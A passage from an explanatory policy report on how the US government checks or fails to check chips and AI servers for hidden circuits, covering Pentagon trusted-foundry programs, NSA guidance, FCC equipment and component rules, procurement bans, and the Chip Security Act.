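| NIST, the standards agency | Publishes guidance | Any, if the owner chooses to follow it |
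| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Authorizes equipment after radio tests | Most electronics sold in the US |

### Accrediting the people who make the chip

The Pentagon's oldest method is to control who makes a chip. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies that design, manufacture, test or distribute chips, and reviews each accreditation every year. An accredited plant can make classified chips because it keeps the design away from people without the right clearance. DMEA judges the supplier's staff and procedures, so accreditation doesn't mean anyone has searched the finished chips for a trojan.

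The best-known accredited plants belong to GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's chip business in a deal announced in 2014. The Pentagon relied on this one source for its most advanced trusted chips. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the Pentagon had neglected alternatives and faced difficult and possibly expensive decisions. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge manufacturing processes.

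Congress later ordered an independent review, and Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, assembled 27 experts from government, industry and universities. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reported that DMEA had accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process that March and had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. TSMC makes NVIDIA's data center GPUs on processes several generations ahead of that. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion to set up secure production of leading-edge military chips. This may narrow the gap for custom chips, but NVIDIA's GPUs would still come from TSMC.

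The panel also found that a trusted foundry mainly protects secrets and "assumes but does not verify" that normal commercial practice keeps a chip free of tampering. An employee with a security clearance could still add a circuit, and the panel considered it impossible to prove that no one had.

Most military chips don't go through this system. Coleman reported that the vast majority of chips in Pentagon systems are commercial products, and that the Pentagon orders custom ones only as a last resort. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction to all parts of the Pentagon, requires officials to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". For chips in general, officials can use an accredited supplier, evidence that the risks are under control, or another risk-based method that the head of their organization approves. An NVIDIA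 GPU is a commercial product, so officials would normally use one of the last two options to buy it.

### Checking the evidence instead

In May 2020 a senior Pentagon research official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The Pentagon would instead assume that nothing it bought was safe until someone had validated it. The plan for custom chips, called quantifiable assurance, uses data that commercial companies already collect.

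Modern foundries constantly measure their wafers to catch manufacturing faults, and analysts can search these records for signs of tampering. Such signs include an unexplained delay, which might have given someone time to interfere with a batch, or a difference in how the foundry treated the Pentagon's wafers. During design, engineers can also arrange a chip's cells to make it harder to add gates unnoticed.

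This method suits leading-edge factories, which are highly automated and record a lot of data. Its main weakness is that the foundry supplies the data. The records could expose a rogue employee who can't alter them, but they would be much less useful if the foundry's managers were the suspects.

The Pentagon tried the method in a program called RAMP, led by Microsoft. Two design teams completed three chip designs for manufacture at two foundries, and both foundries provided the data the government requested. The checks found previously undetected inconsistencies and vulnerabilities. However, companies reported their data in different ways, and their reluctance to share trade secrets was a major obstacle. Coleman also objected to the method's name, arguing that assurance can't be measured, although experts can evaluate evidence for it.

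The 2025 instruction uses the term "evidence-based assurance", which the Department of Defense defines as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, the handling of licensed circuit blocks and the use of an accredited supplier. The instruction doesn't set a minimum number of chips to test or require anyone to take one apart. Two programs could therefore both follow it and examine their chips very differently.

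Even a customer that pays for a chip's development may not get the whole design. A program for new military GPS receivers needed a more advanced manufacturing process than any accredited plant offered, and took more than two years to arrange access to such a process. It then required its contractors to hand over all their design information, but licensing and confidentiality agreements kept critical circuit blocks out of the files. This limited how far government engineers could rebuild and verify the design. The Pentagon has far less influence over the commercial GPUs that NVIDIA designs for customers around the world.

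### Laboratories that work on request

JFAC is a federation of existing organizations. According to the NSA's *Field Programmable Gate Array Level of Assurance 1 Best Practices* (2024), the hardware laboratories that helped write the guidance belong to the NSA, Air Force, Navy and Army. The laboratories answer to different commands. A weapons program that wants help contacts a coordination center, which finds a suitable laboratory, and the program pays for the work.

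The Department of Defense's *Science and Technology (S&T) Program Protection* page describes JFAC's job as helping programs find this expertise, identifying gaps in capability and recommending research. The Pentagon can use a chip without first sending it to a JFAC laboratory.

The US government also publishes advice on how thoroughly to protect a chip. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, which depend on how much harm the country would suffer if a system failed and how important the chip is to that system. *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) applies these levels to fully custom chips and to chips with reprogrammable logic, such as FPGAs. Of the 14 reports that the NSA lists, eight have FPGAs in the title and none is specifically about GPUs.

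The first two reports on custom chips came out in August 2026. One catalogs threats in 18 categories, including compromised design software and licensed circuit blocks (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). The other recommends protections for the lowest assurance level. It gives each user several options to choose from, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Reports on the two higher levels are still to come.

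Engineers following this guidance rate an attack by the access, technology and money it would take, the value of its effect, and how precisely the attacker could target it. A trojan that needs a rogue foundry employee and might damage any customer's chips would get a different rating from one that lets an attacker disable a particular missile at a chosen time.

An AI GPU would fall largely outside the NSA's new guidance even if the Pentagon had ordered it as a custom chip. Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, notes that the guidance mainly covers packages with a single die, though parts of it may still apply to others. A Rubin GPU has two compute dies and several stacks of memory. The guidance also excludes firmware, which runs throughout an AI server. Rambus has a commercial interest in more security work on multi-chip packages, but anyone can check these limits in the guidance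 itself.

### What DARPA and NIST add

DARPA has paid for research on hidden circuits since at least 2007, when it started a program called TRUST to find malicious changes in chips. A later program, IRIS, worked on determining what a chip does without a complete specification, which is close to the problem an inspector faces when they suspect the designer. The intelligence agencies' RAVEN program worked on faster imaging of a chip's layers.

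Other DARPA programs aim to prevent tampering. SHIELD, announced in 2014, set out to develop a security chip about a tenth of a millimeter wide that a manufacturer could put inside another chip's package. A buyer could query it to check that the part was genuine and nobody had tampered with it on the way. This would help against counterfeiters, but a genuine chip with a trojan in its original design would still pass. AISS, which began in 2020, develops software that adds protections during design. NVIDIA could use such software, but its customers cannot add the protections to a finished GPU. DARPA's role is to develop methods, and there is no public sign that any of these programs has led to regular inspection of commercial AI chips.

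NIST writes guidance that other organizations can adopt. Its 2018 firmware guidelines explain how a computer should protect its stored code, detect unauthorized changes and restore a good copy. A practical guide from 2022 shows how a computer maker can sign a list of a machine's parts so the buyer can compare the list with what arrives. Like attestation, the signed list helps against a dishonest shipper or assembler but not a dishonest maker.

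NIST is at an earlier stage with chips. Its report IR 8532 covers a workshop where experts discussed priorities for semiconductor security, including measures and metrics based on reference data sets. Good reference data would help because researchers now test their trojan detectors on small, repetitive public collections. The report doesn't provide a test that a data center operator could run.

### What FCC approval means

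The FCC's authorization process covers far more hardware than the Pentagon's checks do, but its main purpose is to prevent electronics from interfering with radio communications. An engineer runs a sample of the device, often in a shielded room, and uses an antenna to measure its emissions at different frequencies. For example, in the band that includes FM radio, digital equipment for commercial use may produce a field of at most 150 microvolts per meter, measured 10 meters away. If the device has its own transmitter, the engineer also checks the transmitter's power and frequencies.

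The laboratory doesn't have to read the firmware, compare the chips with their layouts or look for unexplained logic. A GPU with a trojan could pass as long as it didn't emit too much radio noise. The test might catch an undeclared transmitter, but only if it was active during the test. The test also covers only the sample the maker supplied, which may differ from the servers that customers receive.

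Recent FCC rules concern who does this testing. TechRadar's *Federal regulator to ban all Chinese labs from vetting US-bound devices* reports that 75% of US-bound devices are tested in China. The FCC had already decided to stop recognizing laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. By April 2026, it had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories (FCC, 2026). That month, it also created a faster review for devices tested in the United States or in countries with suitable agreements.

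In October 2026 the FCC went further and decided to stop recognizing any laboratory in mainland China, whoever owns it, from December 1, 2028, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026), a law firm's summary. The rule also covers laboratories in other places that lack a mutual recognition or reciprocal trade agreement with the United States. A company can't avoid it by putting its headquarters in Singapore and doing the tests in Shenzhen. The approved places include Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia and Vietnam.

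Devices authorized before the deadline keep their approval, so a company could still sell one in 2030 based on a test done in Shenzhen in 2028. Steptoe adds that the FCC is considering whether to extend the rule to equipment that suppliers declare compliant themselves. Servers without radios can generally use that simpler procedure, which doesn't require an FCC-recognized laboratory, so the October rule may have little effect on them.

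In his April statement, FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to foreign adversaries certifying devices as "safe for the U.S. market". His concern is reasonable, since a hostile laboratory might falsify a report or conceal a transmitter. But the word "safe" could mislead a buyer, because an honest US laboratory would make the same radio measurements and be just as likely to miss a dormant trojan. The FCC's separate Covered List excludes equipment mainly because of its supplier, and doesn't involve testing for hidden circuits either.

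### How well the complaints hold up

Some of the strongest criticism comes from inside the government. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Pentagon had missed a January 2021 deadline for setting security standards for the chips it buys. The NSA had declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand its capacity quickly enough. The JFAC laboratories also lacked the capacity for all the requests they received, and the Pentagon's senior microelectronics official had no authority to prioritize them.

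These findings rest on internal documents and interviews, and Pentagon officials agreed with both of the inspector general's recommendations. A year later, Coleman still considered JFAC under-resourced and reported that many people in the Pentagon didn't know what its laboratories could do. The panel concluded that the national security community lacked the tools, standards and workforce to deal fully with leading-edge chips. The 2025 instruction and the NSA's new reports show some progress since then, but not whether the laboratories now have enough people and equipment.

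A lack of money alone doesn't explain the shortage. The Pentagon requested $509 million for its trusted microelectronics program in the 2022 budget, including $243 million for secure design and quantifiable assurance. Coleman's panel couldn't work out how much of the program's funding and staff supported the new method. According to the figures it received, the pilot programs had the equivalent of only about four full-time staff.

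The claim that the government **examines too few chips** is harder to test because no public source gives the number. Limited laboratory capacity makes the claim plausible. The RAMP pilot covered three chip designs, but it was a trial of the method, so that figure doesn't show how many chips the government inspects overall.

Critics are also right that the government often **doesn't know who made a part**. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reported that more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to the goods the Pentagon buys. The main federal purchasing database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96% of spending on these goods, but it records only one country for a whole product, not where the components came from. For the F-35 fighter, 114 of 115 contracts list the United States, although officials know the data on its suppliers are incomplete.

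GAO mentions backdoors as one reason to worry about foreign suppliers, but it audited records of parts' origins and didn't look for hidden functions or report finding any. The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations, which included testing whether contracts could require suppliers to say where parts come from. Some officials thought suppliers already had this information, while others expected the requirement to cost too much.

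Another complaint is that **one inspection can't cover a server's whole life**. The Pentagon's policy formally runs from a chip's first concept to its disposal, but checks after delivery depend heavily on the individual program. FCC certification bodies check some products already on the market, but these checks are for compliance with radio rules. A firmware update could add a backdoor without changing a server's radio emissions.

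For commercial technology, the Pentagon still relies partly on suppliers' own statements. In a June 2025 memo, Katherine Arrington, then acting as its chief information officer, described these self-attestations as one part of the government's approach. She wrote that the Pentagon was exploring stronger ways to verify software, including independent assessments. Such checks could help with firmware, but they would not reveal extra gates in a chip.

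Outside critics have made more dramatic claims about private data centers. The consulting firm Gladstone AI argued in a 2025 report that all leading US AI data centers are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. The firm visited a data center run by a large US technology company, together with former special forces personnel, and interviewed officials and operators. It described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

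The public version leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check this estimate. Much of the report's concern about China involves supply. Chinese factories make many of the transformers, generators and other parts that an operator would need to recover from an attack, and China could delay shipments even if none of the parts had backdoors. Gladstone also advises the US government on AI security, so it has some interest in officials taking the problem seriously.

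Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that American AI companies' defenses are too weak to stop Chinese intelligence services. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked NVIDIA. His opinion is informed, but it concerns espionage in general, and the theft of a company's files doesn't show that anyone altered its chips. Neither Allen nor Gladstone appears to have evaluated how the government inspects chips.

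Still, the narrower complaint about private data centers is correct. JFAC's laboratories work for the Pentagon, NIST gives advice, the FCC measures radio emissions, and CISA warns companies about known flaws. None of them examines private data centers' GPUs for hidden circuits, although companies such as Microsoft and Google may do their own checks. This gap also affects the government when it rents computing power from those companies.

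Coleman raised a different objection, that the Pentagon's past security efforts had focused on the wrong stage, the manufacture of masks and wafers. The panel rated tampering as least likely at this stage and most likely during design, packaging, testing and configuration. It thought an attacker would find it extremely difficult to alter an advanced wafer process without someone noticing.

The panel's view conflicts with the emphasis of much academic research, which often assumes a hostile foundry. It is based on a consensus of experts, some from the chip industry, not on an experiment. But it fits the public record, which has no confirmed case of a trojan added at a foundry. If the panel is right, moving GPU production to Arizona or Texas would leave many of the easier opportunities for attackers in place.

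### The case against inspecting everything

The Senate Armed Services Committee has also criticized the Pentagon for being too cautious. In an April 2022 memo that the DoD Inspector General published, a senior Pentagon research official argued that nobody could plan a transition to quantifiable assurance until it was proven to give enough protection, and that its effects on costs and schedules were still unknown. That July, the committee objected that the Pentagon was creating "an insurmountable hurdle" by demanding proof that the method was at least as good as a trusted foundry.

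A strict rule can leave soldiers with older chips, and getting an exception can take a long time, as it did for the GPS program. Nobody has proved that a trusted foundry prevents tampering, or that the alternative does, so a trusted foundry is a poor standard for judging the alternative.

Cost is a strong argument against destroying large random samples of GPUs, but a weaker one against examining a single chip of each important design. One electron microscope might take about 250 days to photograph a die the size of the H100's, so four microscopes could photograph five designs a year. Preparing the dies and reviewing millions of possible mismatches would add a lot of work, and NVIDIA would have to share its layouts. The US government, which has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chip security, could still do this. The examination could find only alterations that the foundry made to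 every chip of a design.

There is no public case of a trojan in an AI chip, but attackers are known to have exploited a flaw in the remote-management software of AI servers. An agency with a limited budget would therefore probably prevent more harm by checking firmware first, though the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that AI chips contain no trojans.

Many officials prefer restricting suppliers to inspecting their products. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2024), intelligence about a supplier helps officials decide whether to use its critical components. This approach can work even when no test would find a dormant trojan. It makes particular sense for simple parts with several makers, such as optical transceivers, because a buyer can switch to another at a moderate cost.

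It is less effective against a spy at an approved company or someone who tampers with a server during shipping. It also depends on knowing who the suppliers are, and GAO found that the Pentagon often doesn't know. There are also few alternatives for the most advanced GPUs, so the Pentagon can exclude a Chinese transceiver maker more easily than it can do without TSMC.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can judge the policies and budgets much better than the laboratories' results. The Pentagon doesn't publish how many chips JFAC has examined, whether they included AI GPUs or how often its inspectors miss planted trojans. The Defense Intelligence Agency analyzes threats from suppliers, but the inspector general's 2020 report on that work is classified. The DoD Inspector General's 2022 evaluation is public, but some passages are blacked out, including one right after a statement that the Pentagon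 lacked access to suitable leading-edge foundries in the United States.

The same problem affects audits of commercial products. The DoD Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) concerns the program that certifies commercial products for national security systems. Only a redacted version is public, and the report's original markings bar foreigners from seeing the full one. An allied government that relies on the same products may therefore be unable to learn what the auditors found.

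The government's secret checks could be better than the public record suggests. The NSA may have taken apart every recent NVIDIA GPU and found nothing. It may also have found a trojan and kept quiet to watch the attacker or to protect the source that led to it. Outsiders can't tell from public silence whether either of these happened or nobody looked.

The government could reveal more about its chip checks without exposing its sources. One team could plant changes in the layout files of several chips, as researchers did in the public test of 40 alterations, and a JFAC laboratory could search for them without knowing where they were. The Pentagon could then publish the detection rate, the number of false alarms and the time the work took. Outsiders could judge its ability to find a trojan far better from those results than from another list of recommended practices.

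## What does US law require, and what does it leave unchecked?

The Pentagon can examine its own chips as thoroughly as it likes, but private companies buy most AI servers. The hardware laws that affect these companies mainly concern who made a product or where. A company can usually comply by identifying its suppliers and avoiding the banned ones, without examining any hardware.

### What the government may buy

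Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, restricts equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Federal agencies cannot buy a system in which these companies' telecommunications or video surveillance equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they have also been barred from signing contracts with a company that uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Large cloud companies sell to the government, so this rule affects many private data centers.

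Before bidding, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses the equipment. Under federal purchasing rules, this means searching information the company already has, and no audit is required. The company can therefore comply by checking its purchase records for five named companies and their subsidiaries.

Section 5949 of the 2023 act takes the same approach to chips. From December 2027, agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, YMTC or CXMT. SMIC makes processors and other chips for outside customers, and the other two make memory. Officials can extend the ban to other companies that China or a few other countries control. A chip may pass through several suppliers before it reaches the company that sells the server, but Congress allowed contractors to rely on their suppliers' certifications without independent audits. The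 ban does not cover electronics that contractors use in their own buildings.

This rule would prohibit a harmless YMTC memory chip, but not a GPU to which an employee of an approved foundry had added a trojan.

Under a 2018 law, the secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence can also order agencies to keep a product out of their systems or remove it. A council of agencies first assesses the risk and may use intelligence or technical findings. Contractors then have to check a government website for new orders at least every three months and report any forbidden product they find. The law doesn't require anyone to inspect the product before the order, though someone may have done so, and contractors only have to look for names listed in the orders.

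### Rules for private companies

The Commerce Department has the broadest power over private purchases. It can review deals involving information and communications technology designed, made or supplied by a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China. It can block a deal or attach conditions if it finds the risk unacceptable. Those conditions could include an independent inspection, but the rules don't require one.

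In 2024 Commerce used this power to ban sales of software from Kaspersky, the Russian company that found the attack on its employees' iPhones. Commerce's main argument was that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to cooperate, not that inspectors had found a backdoor. Commerce has been more cautious about data centers. According to a later Reuters article in The Indian Express, Reuters reported in February 2026 that Commerce had shelved a group of restrictions on China, including one on data center equipment, after a trade truce in October 2025.

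The FCC's Covered List now affects far more products. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC maintains the list, but Congress and national security agencies decide what goes on it. Models authorized before their listing can stay on sale, but new models need their own authorization.

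The FCC's Covered List at first named particular companies. Since December 2025 it has also included whole categories of foreign-made products: drones, consumer routers, power inverters that communicate with the grid, and advanced robots (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026).

A manufacturer in one of these categories can apply for an exemption. Mondaq's *FCC “Covered List”监管升级* (2026), a Chinese-language guide for companies, lists three main parts of the application: who owns and controls the company, where its components come from, and how it plans to manufacture in the United States. This is strong evidence that the system is mainly about origin. If the government were mainly concerned about hidden functions, it would make more sense to ask for the product's firmware and design files.

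### The rule on components

Until October 2026, a device from an unlisted company could generally contain a Huawei chip and still get FCC authorization, unless the chip was part of a ready-made radio module. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a July order, closed this gap for "logic-bearing" hardware, which includes almost every part that processes data. If a device contains such a part made by a listed company, the FCC won't authorize it if it would have refused the same device made by that company. The rule took effect on 13 October and doesn't apply to devices authorized earlier.

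The FCC applies the rule only to communications equipment that needs its authorization. For Huawei, the list covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. A network switch with a Huawei chip would probably fall under the rule, but it is less clear whether a GPU server with the same chip would.

On 22 October the FCC announced the first two products it had blocked under the rule, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained the Hi3516CV610, a video chip from Huawei's chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* describes the chip's built-in AI processor, which can recognize faces, pets and parcels. These features are advertised, so they aren't evidence of a backdoor. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called video devices with such chips an obvious and unacceptable risk, but the FCC didn't report finding any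 hidden function in them.

The FCC also didn't explain how it had found the chips. Infobae's *Estados Unidos bloqueó por primera vez dos aparatos por llevar un chip* (2026) notes that applicants must submit photographs of the circuit and certify that the product contains no forbidden components. A photograph may identify a chip by its markings but can't show what the chip does.

Even checking suppliers' names can be difficult. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) points out that there is no complete list of the companies whose components the FCC forbids, because the ban extends to subsidiaries and affiliates. Device makers therefore have to investigate their own suppliers. Huawei gave the FCC a list of subsidiaries in 2023 and has never updated it. The list left out HiSilicon, though Huawei may have had no duty to include a chip designer, because the rule at that time covered only subsidiaries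 that made finished equipment.

The FCC deliberately left two large gaps. It didn't ban firmware or software from listed companies, saying that the idea lacked support in the public comments and that a ban would be hard to enforce. A controller made by an approved company could therefore run firmware that a listed company wrote. The FCC also decided not to ban parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control, so many Chinese components remain legal. One commenter asked the FCC to add the chipmakers named in section 5949 to its list, but the FCC replied that it can't add companies on its own initiative.

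Trade groups objected that the term "logic-bearing" was too vague and would include harmless parts. One argued that the FCC should restrict only parts that can redirect or read users' data. The FCC answered that a tampered encryption chip could stay dormant for years, and that a part could disrupt communications without reading anything. Its technical argument is sound, since a hardware trojan doesn't have to spy. But the FCC also accepted that such tampering would be "exceptionally difficult to detect", and it chose to restrict suppliers instead of requiring a search for tampered parts.

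The FCC is now considering further measures. The law firm Pillsbury lists proposals to require detailed parts lists, register devices that manufacturers approve themselves, and ban all components from listed companies, not just those with logic. According to Mondaq, the FCC estimates that a parts list would cost up to $10,000 for hardware and less than $5,000 for software. If one hardware list covered a server model that sold 10,000 units, it would cost at most a dollar per server. Another proposal would make authorizations expire after ten years, so the FCC could regularly review older equipment.

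### The draft ban on optical transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. According to The Indian Express, the FCC would ban new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Officials hoped to publish the measure in 2026, but the sources warned that the FCC could still change or drop it.

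The ban would probably hit Zhongji Innolight hardest. The Chinese company has 27% of the world market for data center transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research. In June the Pentagon added it to a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Covered List. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that industry officials were anxious about how broad the ban might be.

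The ban doesn't appear to have taken effect. Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle*, reported in mid-September that Chinese transceivers had avoided FCC restrictions, and Legal 500's 10 November list of banned categories did not include these transceivers. If the FCC follows its usual practice, data centers could keep buying models it has already authorized. The ban would then reduce future dependence on Chinese suppliers without requiring anyone to check the modules already in use.

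### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. It could add a tracking function to exported AI chips, but it wouldn't require anyone to check chips for functions that buyers don't want.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's House sponsor, offered a full version of it as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) covers advanced AI chips under US export controls, and computers containing them, if they are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switch chips. The text doesn't direct Commerce to include companies that only manufacture chips, so the duty would probably fall on NVIDIA but not on TSMC.

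Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports or moves between or within foreign countries. It could accept:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it has accounted for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification, which uses reply times to estimate where a chip is;
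- another method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to China or another country of concern.

An exported chip therefore wouldn't necessarily get a new function. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the chip, though it doesn't forbid one. The version of the bill that Congress published in 2025 was stricter and would have required location verification for every covered product within 180 days.

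Under the June text, Commerce would start studying the options on the day the bill became law. It would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalize them. After two years, and annually for three more, it would report on possible improvements and could then require them.

The text creates no automatic **duty to report diversion**, but Commerce "may" require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, when a mechanism can't rule out that a chip has gone to a forbidden country. Commerce would first have to allow a reasonable time for repairs. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would be more intrusive than a single ping, which doesn't identify the user.

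The June text makes clear that Congress is not directing Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But the text doesn't forbid either. In its later reviews, Commerce could study any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and a future secretary might argue that this included remote shutdown. Opponents could reply that Congress had specifically named kill switches as something it wasn't asking for.

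The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticized a passage in the 2025 Senate bill that would have required officials to study ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. The passage's absence from the June text reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

The June text requires Commerce to analyze whether improved mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. This is the closest the text comes to an inspection, but Commerce would study the tracking method rather than search the chip. The requirements also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, so an American buyer would get no extra checks.

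The bill is now close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act, but that the White House had not endorsed it.

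On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the final defense bill. His was the last approval the act needed from a lawmaker, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said that the act had changed very little and that negotiators could publish the final text within days. Both chambers still have to vote on the bill, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

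One objection is that foreign customers will turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

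The comparison is imperfect because the Chip Security Act would attach a condition to exports, not treat the chips as weapons. Commerce could also recommend looser export rules for chips with a security mechanism. But a foreign buyer that already suspects American chips of containing hidden functions may not find a compulsory tracker reassuring, even a disclosed one.

### What each measure checks

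| Measure | What triggers it | Who has to comply | What they have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Equipment from five named Chinese companies | Federal agencies and contractors | The contractor's own records |
| Section 5949, from December 2027 | Chips from three named Chinese companies, or others that officials add | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Suppliers' certifications |
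| Exclusion orders | An order against a company or product | Federal agencies and contractors | The government's list of orders |
| Commerce transaction rules | A link to a foreign adversary and an unacceptable risk | Companies and people under US jurisdiction | Whatever Commerce demands in each case |
| FCC Covered List | A listed company or category of foreign-made product | Companies that want to sell new models | Whether the product is on the list |
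| FCC component rule | A logic-bearing part from a listed company | Companies that want to sell new models | Who made the parts |
| Draft transceiver ban | New foreign models, with exemptions | Probably importers and manufacturers | Probably where the module comes from |
| Chip Security Act, not yet law | Export or transfer abroad of an advanced AI chip | Exporters and others that Commerce specifies | Where the chip is |

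The claim that US law restricts hardware by origin is therefore largely correct for the first seven measures, but none of the eight imposes a general duty to search chips for hidden circuits.

### Who has to check a private company's AI server?

Suppose an Ohio company with no federal contracts buys a rack of NVIDIA servers for its own use. The manufacturer must make sure the servers meet the FCC's limits on radio emissions and, where the component rule applies, contain no forbidden parts. The measures in the table don't require the manufacturer, the buyer or the government to look for extra gates in the GPUs or compare the servers' firmware with the official files.

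If the same company sold services to the government, section 889 would require it to search its records for equipment from the five companies, but not to open a server. Other laws and private contracts may require reasonable security, and after a breach a court might decide that the company should have checked its firmware. That is much less definite than a rule specifying in advance what to inspect.

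Of the proposals discussed here, the FCC's parts lists would help an inspector most, because they would make extra parts on a board easier to spot. But a list would name a GPU without describing its circuits, so a board could match its list exactly and still have a trojan inside the GPU.

### China and the European Union

China and the European Union require more security testing of commercial products than the United States does. China's Cybersecurity Law requires certain network equipment, including some powerful servers, to pass security testing or certification before sale. Operators of critical infrastructure also need a government review before they buy products that could affect national security. After one such review in 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China told these operators to stop buying from the US memory maker Micron, but published no technical evidence. The EU's Cyber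 Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, covers most connected hardware and software, wherever it comes from. Manufacturers must assess risks, take care with other companies' components, test their products' security regularly and fix vulnerabilities. Most can assess their own products, but some sensitive categories need an outside assessor. Neither system appears to require anyone to take a GPU apart and compare it with its layout.

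### Should the law require testing?

Supporters of a testing duty could cite the FCC's argument that device makers should bear the cost of checking their suppliers because users have "no ability to inspect or audit" the components. The same argument applies to a hidden circuit in a component from an approved supplier. Data center operators may also spend less on inspections than would be best for everyone, because their customers bear part of the damage from an attack in lost data and services.

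Restrictions on origin can't stop backdoors or flaws introduced at American companies. In its order, the FCC agreed with a commenter that "[a] single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain" could compromise a chip, and that actor could work for an American company. The flaw that attackers exploited in AI servers' remote-management software came from AMI, a US company, so none of the supplier bans would have kept it out.

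Congress could also require NVIDIA to show an independent laboratory its chip layouts, which the company has little reason to show to a single customer. The laboratory could examine one chip of each major design and share the result with every buyer.

The first argument against official certification is that a dormant trojan could pass most of the tests, and a certificate might make buyers less careful. Photographing a chip's layers is also slow, and NVIDIA releases new designs every year or two. The Pentagon's laboratories have struggled to meet their own demand, so the government would have to train people or rely on private laboratories that manufacturers might choose and pay.

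Collecting the layouts of every leading AI chip in one laboratory would also make it an obvious target for spies, and an attacker could use a stolen layout to design a better trojan. If the US required NVIDIA to hand over its layouts, China could cite that law when demanding them as a condition of sale. NVIDIA might then have to either share its layouts with China or stop selling there.

These objections apply much less to a duty to check firmware. Operators can already use attestation to compare a GPU's firmware with NVIDIA's reference values, and software can repeat the comparison across thousands of machines at little cost. A law could require operators to run the check when a server arrives and after each update, and to investigate any mismatch. The check wouldn't expose a backdoor that NVIDIA had approved, and some components don't support it. But it would address a kind of attack that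 has already happened, without making any company share its chip designs.
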